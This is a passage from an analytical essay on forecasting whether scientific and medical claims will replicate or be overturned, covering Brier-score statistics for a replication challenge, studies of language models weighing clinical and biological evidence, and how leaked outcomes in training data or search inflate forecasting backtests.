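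Its ranking of the practices might still be useful, and correcting the base rate takes fairly few known outcomes. Estimating the base rate from *n* outcomes adds ō(1 − ō)/n to the Brier score on average, which is only about 0.007 with 25 medical outcomes.

Correcting what the model has learned about individual features such as p-values is harder, because their meaning varies between fields. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) estimated the chance that a finding with a p-value of 0.05 would replicate in a study of the same size. It was 25% for laboratory experiments in economics, 22% for psychology and 10% for social-science experiments in *Science* and *Nature*. A model that had learned the economics figure would greatly overestimate the chance for the experiments in *Science* and *Nature*, even though all three groups are closely related.

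Physics is even further from social science. Particle physicists usually announce a discovery only when a result is at least five standard errors from zero, so a model that had learned from p-values in social science would rate almost every announced discovery as likely to hold up. But a tiny p-value doesn't rule out faulty equipment. In 2011, neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light in a measurement that was about six standard errors from the expected value, mainly because of a loose cable.

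### How much could be chance

A forecaster who says 72% or 28% for every claim, and is perfectly calibrated, provides a useful yardstick. When the more likely outcome occurs, the Brier penalty is 0.28², or 0.078. When it does not, the penalty is 0.72², or 0.518. The expected score is

0.72 × 0.078 + 0.28 × 0.518 ≈ 0.20

The two penalties differ by 0.44, so the standard deviation of the penalty for a single claim is 0.44 × √(0.72 × 0.28), or about 0.198. Dividing this by the square root of the number of claims gives the standard error of the average score.

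| Claims | Standard error | Range expected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.031 | 0.14 to 0.26 |
| 132 | 0.017 | 0.17 to 0.24 |

With 41 claims, this forecaster would score worse than 0.25 about one time in twelve, despite having skill. A test needs about 130 claims to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference between this forecaster and one who always says 50%. Rounds 1 and 2 were about that size, and round 3 was less than a third as large. If several claims came from the same paper, their outcomes probably tended to agree, which would make the true standard errors larger.

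It is also easy to beat 0.25 by luck. A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 55% and 45% for each claim will beat it if at least 22 of the 41 forecasts lean the right way, which happens 38% of the time. With three separate attempts and only the best one counted, the chance rises to 76%. In round 3, 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25, which is therefore very weak evidence of skill.

Counting only a team's best entry also overstates the skill of good teams. If a team enters three equally good sets of forecasts with unrelated errors, the best one will on average score about 0.85 standard errors better than the team's true level. That is 0.026 on 41 claims and 0.015 on 132. A team's three entries are usually similar, so the real advantage is smaller. If their scores had a correlation of 0.8, it would be about 0.012 and 0.007 respectively. The Center for Open Science reported in its preprint on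 the first two rounds that "nearly all" round 2 models beat 0.25, so the good result in that round did not depend on choosing the best entries. This advantage makes the round 1 result look worse, because the ten teams submitted 30 sets and none beat 0.25.

The replication rates of the top and bottom fifths are better evidence. In round 2 each fifth contained 26 claims. For a single team with the reported rates of 78% and 33%, the 45-point gap would be nearly four standard errors, so it would be very unlikely to arise by chance. In round 3 each fifth had only about eight claims, and the 32-point gap would be less than one and a half standard errors. Averaging over 15 teams makes these gaps only somewhat more reliable, because every team forecast the same claims, and a few replications that failed by bad luck would lower most teams' scores.

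### Comparing the teams with people

The median AUC in round 2 was 0.66, lower than the 0.76 for SCORE's human forecasters, but the two figures are hard to compare. Mody and colleagues based the human figure on 37 replications, while the Challenge used 130 claims, and either set may have been easier to forecast. The 95% confidence interval around 0.66 would run from about 0.57 to 0.75 for a single team, and the interval around the human figure is even wider.

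The accuracy figures have the same problem. The experts' success rate reported in The New York Times was also based on 132 replications, but nothing shows that these tested the 132 claims of round 1.

The Center's preprint reports that the best round 2 models matched or beat earlier forecasts of the same claims, though the result varied with the forecasts chosen for comparison. Its abstract does not specify how many claims each comparison covered or whether the earlier forecasts were human or automated. Organisers can also identify the best models only after seeing the outcomes, which favours those models in such a comparison. The result is promising, but it is not yet evidence that automated forecasters have overtaken people.

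Chakravorti and colleagues did match the claims properly in their experiment, but its people-only markets covered only 15 claims, too few to settle the question.

### The target of 0.20

After round 2, the Center set a harder target. It argued that models would have to score below 0.20 consistently, a 20% improvement on the constant forecast, for automated forecasts to be a workable way of evaluating research. The forecaster who says 72% or 28% almost reaches that target, with an accuracy of 72% and an AUC of 0.72. The round 2 medians were an accuracy of 63% and an AUC of 0.66. In round 3, nearly half the teams scored worse than 0.25, so the field as a whole is not close to meeting the target consistently, even if individual entries sometimes do.

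The target is hard to reach but possible. If half the effects are real and replications have 90% power, a forecaster who knew which effects were real would score about 0.06.

Vu and Faridani provide a more practical comparison, because their forecast uses little more than the original p-values. It starts from the idea that a published result is the true effect plus some luck. Let *z* be the true effect, measured in standard errors, and let *c* be the published result on the same scale, which is 1.96 for a p-value of 0.05. The chance of replication is then

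r = ∫ power(z) φ(c − z) π(z) dz ÷ ∫ φ(c − z) π(z) dz

Here π(z) describes how common each size of true effect is in the field, φ(c − z) is the likelihood that an effect of that size would produce the published result, and power(z) is the chance that a replication would detect it. The formula averages the chance of detection over all the true effects that could have produced the result, giving more weight to the more likely ones. Vu and Faridani estimated π(z) from the original studies alone, after allowing for journals' preference for significant results.

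They compared these forecasts with prediction markets on 70 replicated studies, adjusting for the size of each replication.

| Brier score (lower is better) | p-value forecast | Prediction market |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.188 | 0.226 |
| Psychology | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| *Science* and *Nature* | 0.217 | 0.190 |
| **Average of the three** | **0.216** | **0.220** |

The overall difference of 0.004 is far too small to show that either method is better. The markets scored better, at about 0.19, in the larger pooled set described earlier, which included 24 findings from Many Labs 2. Still, in this comparison, a formula that uses only a paper's test statistics did about as well as dozens of researchers trading for money, and neither averaged below 0.20.

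This makes 0.25 a weak benchmark for the Challenge. Teams had the p-values for many of the claims, so a model could beat 0.25 by using them sensibly. The Center's round 1 results include only a constant and a random baseline. Adding a baseline forecast from the p-values alone would show whether the language models and agents extracted anything more from the papers. It would take more than a thousand claims to show that a model with a true score of 0.20 beats a fixed benchmark of 0.216. Fewer would be enough if both methods forecast the same claims and the organisers compared them claim by claim.

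In August 2026 the Center promised a fuller analysis for the autumn, covering what the Challenge had shown and how far it improved on the SCORE systems. The analysis does not seem to have appeared by early December. Together with the teams' descriptions of their methods, it could help explain the improvement in round 2.

A larger competition, the Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, opens this month. Teams will forecast the results of social-science trials from the plans that researchers file before analysing their data. The pilot has $500,000 in prizes, divided between an open division that allows any model and a reproducible division. The trials test whether policies and programmes work, so they resemble the trials that overturn medical practices more closely than replications do, but most will address new questions instead of re-testing claims that specialists already accept.

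A similar competition on established medical practices looks feasible. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted 1,644 trials of such practices in three journals over at most 15 years, which is more than a hundred a year. Organisers could collect forecasts while trials are still running and score them as the results come out, without paying for any replications.

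## Whether language models can weigh scientific evidence

A language model entered in such a competition would have to judge how well the evidence supports a practice, rather than how often doctors and textbooks recommend it. A model that had learned only how often people repeat a claim would have predicted that the 1996 claim about hormones and the heart would hold up.

Several studies from 2026 measure parts of language models' ability to weigh scientific evidence. They use individual findings, experiments or guideline recommendations, so they provide only indirect evidence about consensus claims.

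### Evidence grades and word counts

In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh tested 22 open models, whose internal activity anyone can inspect. The models had from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. The test material included 20,611 medical claims, each with an evidence grade of high, moderate, low or very low.

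As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Tayebi Arasteh took the list at the end of each claim and fitted a simple formula to predict the claim's grade from it. The median AUC of this readout, averaged over the four grades, was 0.718. Tayebi Arasteh also asked the models to state a grade in words. They were right 22% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and their stated grades had almost no correlation with the correct ones. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt made little difference. Without examples, six models gave no usable answers because they either repeated a single grade or did not follow the format.

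The study's controls count against the conclusion that the models contain good judgements of evidence but fail to express them. A classifier that only counted words and fragments of words had an AUC of 0.789, higher than the readout from any of the 22 models, and adding the models' internal activity to the word counts made its predictions worse. The smallest model had the best readout. When Tayebi Arasteh fitted the readout on two grading systems and tested it on a third, the AUC fell to 0.52, close to guessing. The readout therefore responds largely to vocabulary, so rewording a claim could change its predicted grade even if the evidence behind it stayed the same.

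The grades are also a weak test of judgement. About 96% of the graded claims are findings from single trials, and their grades come from a program that estimates each trial's risk of bias. The best quarter of trials counted as moderate, the middle half as low and the worst quarter as very low. The models saw only a sentence or so about each result. One claim, for example, was that polished surfaces were slightly, but not significantly, rougher than glazed ones, which doesn't show how well the researchers ran the trial. A specialist would probably struggle to grade such claims too. The models' poor grading is therefore limited evidence that they can't judge a body of research when they have it in front of them.

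The readout was also slightly less accurate than always answering "low" would have been. It picked the right grade for 47% of the 3,093 test claims, while always answering "low" would have been right for 49%, because 1,501 of the claims had that grade. Random guessing would be expected to get 25% right.

The collection includes 395 of the medical reversals catalogued by Herrera-Perez and colleagues, but these do not directly test fragility. Tayebi Arasteh labelled them all with the strong grade they supposedly had before the reversal, while the text of the claims comes from catalogue summaries written afterwards. The printed example, about lockable boxes for storing pesticides in Sri Lanka, includes the trial's result and ends by calling it a reversal. The methods section describes a check that compares the readout for reversals before and after each model's *training cutoff*, the date after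 which its training data contain little or nothing. The paper reports no result for this check. The catalogue ends in 2017, years before any of these models' cutoffs, so there were no later reversals to compare.

Across the whole collection, the readout of evidence strength also predicted whether a claim was true, with an AUC of 0.84, because the way the sources had been combined made strength and truth correlated. In a set balanced to remove that correlation, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance.

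### Updating on one experiment at a time

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models the evidence as well as the claim. Their dataset, EDB-Bio, covers how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are associated with human traits. A typical hypothesis is that a particular drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one type of cell. The model receives the results of up to 16 related experiments, such as tests of the same drug in other cells, and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. The correct answer comes from a real experiment that the model isn't shown. The dataset is built so that half the hypotheses are true.

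Claude Opus 5 had an AUC of 0.75 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.74, so their rankings of the hypotheses were useful. But neither had a better Brier score than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. If forecasts for true and false hypotheses follow bell curves of equal width, a perfectly calibrated forecaster with an AUC of 0.75 would score about 0.20 on a set like this one. Poor calibration therefore worsened the models' scores by about 0.05, which erased the advantage their rankings should have given them.

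The models' main error was giving probabilities that were too low. This is partly a product of the test, in which half the hypotheses were true. A drug picked at random usually has no large effect on a gene picked at random, so some scepticism would be sensible outside the test. Telling the models about the 50:50 split improved their calibration a little but made their ranking worse.

Training helped much more. Igoe and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the outcomes of other hypotheses. They used *proper scoring rules*, which, like the Brier score, give a forecaster the best expected score for reporting honest probabilities. They call the resulting models Ibis0. The best of them outputs a probability directly instead of writing it as text, and reached a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUC of 0.82. Letting a trained model reason in text before answering did not improve its forecasts.

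The team then trained the model on two areas of biology and tested it on the third. Calibration carried over, but the ability to rank hypotheses did not. Depending on the area, the model kept 26% to 70% of the Brier score improvement from full training. The calibration result is limited because half the hypotheses in each area were true, so a model only had to learn that one rate, whereas established claims are overturned far less than half the time.

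Igoe and colleagues also measured how far each new result moved a forecast:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(odds after ÷ odds before)

They then compared these movements with the outcomes. A slope they call β equals 1 if a model's updates are the right size and is below 1 if the model overreacts. The slope was below 1 for every model, and as low as 0.13 for the untrained Qwen3 when it answered without reasoning. The Ibis0 version with the best Brier score had a slope of 0.41. Only one version had a slope close enough to 1, at 0.89, that the difference could be due to chance.

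Suppose a model moves from 50% to 80% after one result, so its odds rise from 1 to 4. With a slope of 0.41, the outcomes justify odds of only 4^0.41, or about 1.8, a probability of 64%. With a slope of 0.13, they justify only 54%. A forecaster following a medical claim over several years would risk the same overreaction after each new trial. After the 1998 trial of hormones in women who already had heart disease, an overreacting model might have considered the question settled, four years before the larger trial reported.

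Calibrated forecasts could also help researchers decide what to test. In another test, a program used Ibis0 to estimate how much each of 16 possible experiments would reduce the uncertainty about a hypothesis, and picked the one with the largest estimated reduction. Going from 50% to certainty removes one bit of uncertainty. The program's choices removed 0.155 bits on average, compared with at most 0.062 when a model chose an experiment directly and 0.023 for a random choice. This comparison favours the program, because Ibis0 both guided its choices and measured the results. The program was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 on the probability given to the correct answer.

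### Applying a changed guideline

A model has an easier task once new evidence has changed the official advice, because someone else has already weighed the evidence. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents ChronoEvo, a collection of 1,709 changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines. In the main test, a model received the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, and wrote a current recommendation.

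A second model, GPT-5, judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct and applied the change in full. Suppose a guideline used to recommend a drug for all adults and now recommends it only for those under 60 at high risk. An answer that mentions the high risk but omits the age limit recognises the change without fully applying it.

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied |
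|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol performed best of the 14 models. Some gap between the first and last columns is inevitable, because applying every detail is a stricter standard than noticing the change. The middle column matters more to a patient, and about one answer in twelve there was wrong even though the prompt included the new guidance.

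Two clinicians checked 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers without seeing GPT-5's verdicts. They judged that 277 recognised the guideline change and 156 fully applied it, a wider gap than in GPT-5's verdicts on the same answers. Of the 144 incomplete answers, 61 were clinically incorrect. GPT-5 had also extracted and verified the guideline changes, so it could have introduced errors into the test. The clinicians' check only partly addresses this concern.

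Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 3.0% of its answers when the new guideline added a recommendation, but in 10.7% when the guideline changed the strength or certainty of an existing one. After adjusting for features such as text length, Zeng and colleagues found that the odds of keeping outdated content were 4.4 times as high for changes of strength or certainty. These changes most resemble a fragility estimate, in which the claim stays the same but confidence in it should change.

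When the team also told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the updated evidence, outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share of fully applied changes rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, which suggests that most incomplete answers had some cause other than reliance on the old advice.

### Predicting new results

A forecaster of reversals must go beyond the published evidence and predict what the next trial will find. BrainBench, an early test of this skill, produced very encouraging results in 2024. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues took 200 recent abstracts from a neuroscience journal and wrote a second version of each with a substantially different result. Test-takers had to pick the real abstract from each pair.

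The 15 models averaged 81.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. Counting only the people who rated themselves most expert on each item raised the human figure to 66.2%. Luo and colleagues measured how unexpected each version's text was, given the model's training, and counted the less unexpected version as the model's choice, rather than asking for a written answer. They treated a larger difference between the versions as greater confidence, and the more confident choices were more often right. Versions of the models tuned for conversation did about three percentage points worse than the originals.

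However, choosing between two finished abstracts is easier than forecasting. The scientists wrote the opening sentences after they knew the result, and may have framed the question to fit it. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they were using the rest of the abstract. They may have been reasoning from the methods to the result, or picking up hints in the framing. Luo and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none.

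*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test that does not provide a finished abstract. It has 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. The task is to predict each experiment's outcome from a description of the set-up and the measurements. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a number or an explanation. The 15 models tested, which could not search the web, got 14–26% of the questions right, and experts working in their own subfields got about 20% right. Stronger models have since replaced the newest ones tested (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro), so these figures are a poor guide to what models can do now.

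These percentages can't be compared with BrainBench's, because guessing gets half of BrainBench's questions right and almost none of SciPredict's numerical ones. SciPredict's more useful result is about when to trust a prediction. Sehwag and colleagues asked people and models to rate how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

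The models also did better on the questions that *people* had rated as feasible. An organiser could therefore ask specialists which claims are predictable and use models' forecasts only for those. It is less clear why the models' confidence was informative in BrainBench but not in SciPredict. The questions differ, and BrainBench inferred confidence from the models' internal probabilities, while SciPredict asked for a rating from 1 to 5.

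Models also had trouble choosing relevant background. Facts selected by experts raised accuracy by about three percentage points on average, even when the models could already answer questions about most of those facts. Background that the models wrote for themselves usually lowered accuracy. This is a reason to give a model evidence that people have assembled when it estimates how fragile a claim is, instead of relying on what it can recall.

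### Where models stand in general forecasting

On elections, interest rates and other public events, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the institute reported that AI had probably reached parity. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and now agrees that they are close. (de Neufville has since been working with a company that builds AI forecasters.)

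Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected that the human forecasts in ForecastBench all date from a single round in July 2024. A newer comparison by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids that problem by regularly setting ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in the results published on 1 December, far too little to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. The professionals had led the AI team by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

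This progress makes it more plausible that models could produce good fragility estimates, but questions about consensus claims usually lack the fixed date, frequent news and many similar cases that a question about an election has. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that the main task now is to learn how quickly forecasting skill declines on less conventional questions.

### Whether models repeat the consensus

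Training on the literature could teach a model to favor the majority view. A language model learns by predicting text, and accepted claims appear in far more textbooks, reviews and introductions than objections to them. Training on whether claims were later overturned would not necessarily correct this, because most accepted claims survive. If 5% of claims are overturned, a model that gives every claim a zero chance of being overturned gets a Brier score of 0.05, almost the same as the 0.0475 it would get by giving every claim a 5% chance.

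ForecastBench gives the clearest measure of how much models depend on other people's opinions. Half its questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and forecasters in its main tournament see the market price from ten days before their forecast is due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score for submitting that price unchanged. Scores are calculated as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), after an adjustment for question difficulty, and the maximum is 100.

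| Forecast on market questions, August 2026 | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| **The price itself** | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi, the best AI system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the benchmark's own models barely beat a constant 50%, but they had no search tools, so this understates what a modern forecasting system can do. With the price, they improved by about 16 points but still did worse than if they had copied it. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the price they had seen, and that none clearly beat it after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters, whose score is based on only 57 questions, came closest.

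In several leading anonymous entries, 40–67% of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. The entries may have copied the market, but a good forecaster and a good market should often agree anyway. Following the majority is sound on these questions because market prices are accurate. But it would defeat the purpose of a fragility estimate, which is meant to question the majority's opinion. There is also no record of thousands of settled questions to show how far to trust that opinion.

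A forecaster can also seem accurate without questioning the consensus. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to forecast 24 unpublished results about how people judge men and women who express anger at work. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for those of 119 researchers. The researchers still overestimated gender bias, which earlier studies had led them to expect but which did not reliably appear. Their correlation was high because most of the variation was between the traits that participants rated, such as competence and warmth, and had little to do with gender. GPT-4's high correlation has the same explanation, so it doesn't show whether the model was more sceptical than the researchers about the accepted finding.

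If models share the same bias, asking several of them helps little. In BrainBench, the items that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the others, with an average correlation of 0.75. If the errors of *n* forecasters all have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging them is worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For 15 models and a correlation of 0.75, that is 1.3. The BrainBench figure describes difficulty and not forecasting errors, so this is only an illustration, but agreement among models may be as weak a reassurance as agreement among observational studies with the same flaw. EDB-Bio contains examples of shared mistakes. In the questions about genetic variants, every model gave too much weight to indirect evidence about the same variant, judged by experts' ranking of what was relevant.

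Other evidence, however, suggests that models don't simply repeat established views. The correlation between models and people in BrainBench was only 0.15, which suggests that models don't just reproduce experts' mistakes and could add something to a human panel. The true correlation is probably higher, because each item had only about five human answers, too few to avoid noise. In ChronoEvo, when the prompt included the new guideline, Qwen3-4B kept outdated advice in about 6% of its answers, although 41% were incomplete in some way. Every model in EDB-Bio reacted too much to new results, whereas a model biased toward a prior view would react too little.

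None of these three results shows whether a model can identify a doubtful but widely held belief on its own. Neuroscientists had no settled view on most of the BrainBench experiments, and few people have any opinion about a particular drug and gene. In ChronoEvo, a guideline committee had already announced the change. The models may readily update their answers when given new evidence and still fail to detect that an old consensus rests on weak evidence.

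ForecastBench compared the same models with and without the market price, and a similar comparison could test whether models weigh scientific evidence. Researchers could give a model the evidence for a medical practice as it stood before a decisive trial, once alone and once with a sentence saying that most specialists accept the practice. The added sentence should make the model somewhat more confident, since specialists are usually right. But confidence should rise less when all the supporting studies are observational and could share a flaw, as with hormones, than when several independent kinds of evidence support the practice. If it rose equally for both, the model would be relying on the specialists' agreement without considering the evidence behind it.

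## Telling a forecast from a memory

That comparison would work only if the trial's result were missing from the model's training data. The training data of current models contain the WHI result many times over, in papers, news reports and textbooks. If such a model gives the 1996 claim about hormones and the heart a 90% chance of being overturned, that forecast could come from sound reasoning about the evidence or from recall of the outcome, and the answer would look the same either way. The model can be told to answer as if it were 1998, but according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question.

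### How answers leak into a test

Training data are the most direct route, and a model can benefit without having memorised the answer. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat partial recall as a pull towards the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Suppose a model's forecast is a weighted average of the actual outcome and the forecast it would make without leaked information. The weight on the outcome, *w*, runs from 0 (no recall) to 1 (full recall). Recall multiplies the Brier penalty by (1 − *w*)², so a *w* of 0.5 reduces the penalty by three-quarters.

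If a model that doesn't recall the outcome gives a consensus claim a 5% chance of being overturned, and the claim is overturned, the squared-error penalty is 0.9025. Giving the recalled outcome a weight w of 0.5 raises the forecast to 52.5% and cuts the penalty to 0.226. If the claim had survived, the same weight would have reduced the penalty by less than 0.002. Leakage therefore improves a forecaster's score most on surprising outcomes, including famous reversals, which many people have written about.

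To measure the effect, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open model on text that differed only in whether its news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions included the outcomes. A single document that included the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 such documents improved it by 0.063.

The obvious check is to use only questions whose answers became known after the model's training cutoff. *WorldReasoner* (2026) applies this rule to each model separately, because cutoffs differ. But stated cutoffs are not fully reliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of GPT-4o, when it was told its cutoff was November 2023, a month later than the official date, gave the date of a meeting held that month, though this may have been a guess. It is safer to use only questions whose answers became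 known after the model's release.

Many researchers instead keep the older questions and look for a drop in accuracy after the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so no outcome could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions in that set, because a model's knowledge goes stale, so a drop in accuracy is not proof of a leak. A steady score does not prove that a test is clean either. A sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff is better evidence of leakage, since knowledge goes stale gradually but leaked outcomes stop there. In one comparison, Zhang and Stadie found such a jump for GPT-5.5. This method needs many dated questions on both sides of the cutoff, but the three journals in the largest catalogue of medical reversals yielded only about three dozen reversals a year.

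A model with a search tool can also find later papers. Limiting the search by date often fails, because web pages change without getting a new date and search engines rank old pages using later knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" in pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. A search today for 1998 papers on hormones and the heart would probably favour the sceptical ones for the same reason. The remedy is to search a fixed archive of documents saved at the time, using a program that only matches words.

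Hindsight can shape the wording of a question too. *OracleProto* (2026), a method for replaying past events as forecasting questions, notes that even the order of the answer options may presuppose the outcome. Paleka and colleagues describe a set of questions that a program wrote from news reports. One asked whether a body would turn up in a bin on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Simple classifiers were right on more than 80% of the set's yes-or-no questions. To keep hindsight from shaping the questions, someone who does not know the outcome should write them from documents of the time. Organisers can then check whether a simple program can predict the answers from the wording alone.

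The choice of claims can also reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who saw it in a 2025 test of settled questions could infer that the answer was no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Likewise, "Will this claim be overturned by 2040?" can be settled today only if the answer is yes. People also remember overturned claims better than those that held up. A fair test uses only questions whose deadlines have passed and takes its claims from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as all the strong recommendations in an old guideline.

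### The cancer trial audit

A November 2026 audit, *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026), shows how several of these leaks can occur together. Fezzi asked four language models for the chance that phase 3 cancer trials would run to completion. Phase 3 trials are the large, late-stage trials on which regulators usually base approval. The main set had 675 trials that started after 2015, 166 of which had stopped early. The models received each trial's design from the public register ClinicalTrials.gov, including the disease, the treatments and the rules for who could join, but not its title or registration number.

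One leak was in the design data. When a trial ends, its register entry is updated to replace the planned number of patients with the number who actually joined, which is usually lower than planned if the trial stopped early. The ratio of actual to planned patients alone separated completed trials from stopped ones with an AUC of 0.755. The planned number alone did no better than chance (0.455). A conventional model built from decision trees had an AUC of 0.716 with the actual number and 0.556 without it.

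The language models' forecasts worsened much less when Fezzi withheld the number of patients, and part of the reason may be that the models recognised the trials. Given only the design, they returned the exact eight-digit registration number for 43–69% of trials, which they could not have done by guessing. Asking the models whether they recognised a trial was uninformative, because every model answered yes for at least 89% of them. With only a trial's title and registration number, the models forecast about as well as they did with its design.

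Fezzi then showed that a common safeguard, holding out the most recent cases, did not work because a trial's outcome could be known before its results were posted on the register. Claude Opus 5.5's AUC was 0.915 for results posted by 2022 and 0.886 for those posted from 2025 onwards. These steady scores could reflect recall as well as skill, because every trial in the set had reached its main completion date before Claude's training cutoff, and Claude could name 66% of the trials even in the newest group.

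The decision-tree model cannot recall anything, so its scores should have shown whether the newer trials were harder to forecast. But its AUC fell from 0.789 to 0.550 because the leak had weakened. The stopped trials had recruited a median of 63 patients in the oldest group and 358 in the newest, so a low patient count no longer indicated that a trial had been stopped. The drop made the language models look even better by comparison.

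For a cleaner test, Fezzi collected 136 other trials whose status first became final on or after 1 December 2025, GPT-5.5's training cutoff. The models saw each trial's last register entry from before the change, without the number of patients.

| AUC without patient numbers | Exact trial named | Main set (675) | Final from December 2025 (136) | Final from July 2026 (43) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 0.90 | **0.72** | 0.82 |
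| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 43% | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46% | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

The drop could have occurred because models could no longer recall the outcomes or because the trials were harder to predict. Claude's training data runs to June 2026, so it could have included the outcomes of 93 of the 136 trials. Claude led GPT-5.5 by only 0.01 on those 93, but by 0.24 on the 43 later trials, whose outcomes neither model could have seen. If Claude's advantage came from recall, its lead should have been larger on the earlier trials, so the advantage is probably not due to memory. The size of the lead on the later trials is very uncertain, because only 9 of the 43 had stopped. The 0.72 is a much better guide to the strongest model's skill than the 0.90, though the 95% confidence interval for the 0.72 runs from 0.64 to 0.80.

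Forecasting whether a trial will be completed is also different from forecasting whether it will succeed. Lack of benefit was the reported reason for only 16% of the stopped trials in Fezzi's full collection, while trouble recruiting patients was the reason for 28%. In a fragility estimate, forecasts like these can help estimate the chance that a decisive test will produce results in time, but they are little help in estimating whether the claim would fail that test.

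### CT Open

A live competition avoids most of these problems by asking for forecasts before anyone can know the answers. The Predicting Replicability Challenge did this with unpublished replications, and *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar platform for drug trials that runs four rounds a year. Participants submit forecasts before a three-month window opens, and the organisers score them only on trials whose results first become public during that window. Participants can use any method, including unrestricted web search.

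It is hard to establish that no result was public earlier, because a company may mention one in a financial statement years before it appears in the official register. For each trial, two language models with web search look for any result from before the window opens, including in conference abstracts, press releases and blog posts. The program discards the trial if either model finds one, or if there are no results after that date. A separate search engine then runs three rewritten queries, and another program checks four medical databases. If either finds an early result, the trial is removed.

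Wang and colleagues checked this screening by searching by hand for early results from 50 trials that had passed, spending two to four hours on some of them. They found none for 49 trials, but the lead investigator of the other had posted a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn. The 95% confidence interval for the share of trials without early results is about 89% to almost 100%, so a few leaks per hundred trials are still possible. A search of Embase, a subscription database, found no early results for any trial in the two published test sets.

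Those two sets, Winter 2025 and Summer 2025, contain 605 and 857 questions. The published scores come from running older models on them, not from a live round. Most questions ask whether a treatment will do significantly better than its comparator. The scores below use balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and on those whose correct answer is "no", so guessing scores 50%.

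| Will the treatment do better? | Winter 2025 | Summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 63.8% | 61.6% |
| Neural network | 57.9% | 67.6% |
| o3-mini | 68.3% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.9% | 73.7% |
| **Best model with results of similar trials** | 71.9% | 74.1% |

The language models had a modest lead on these questions. Giving them the results of about 15 similar completed trials added a point or less to the best scores. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) likewise found that relevant earlier knowledge improved models' forecasts of scientific events after their cutoffs but left large gaps. Newer models may do better than those in the table. Accuracy does not show whether the models' probabilities are well calibrated.

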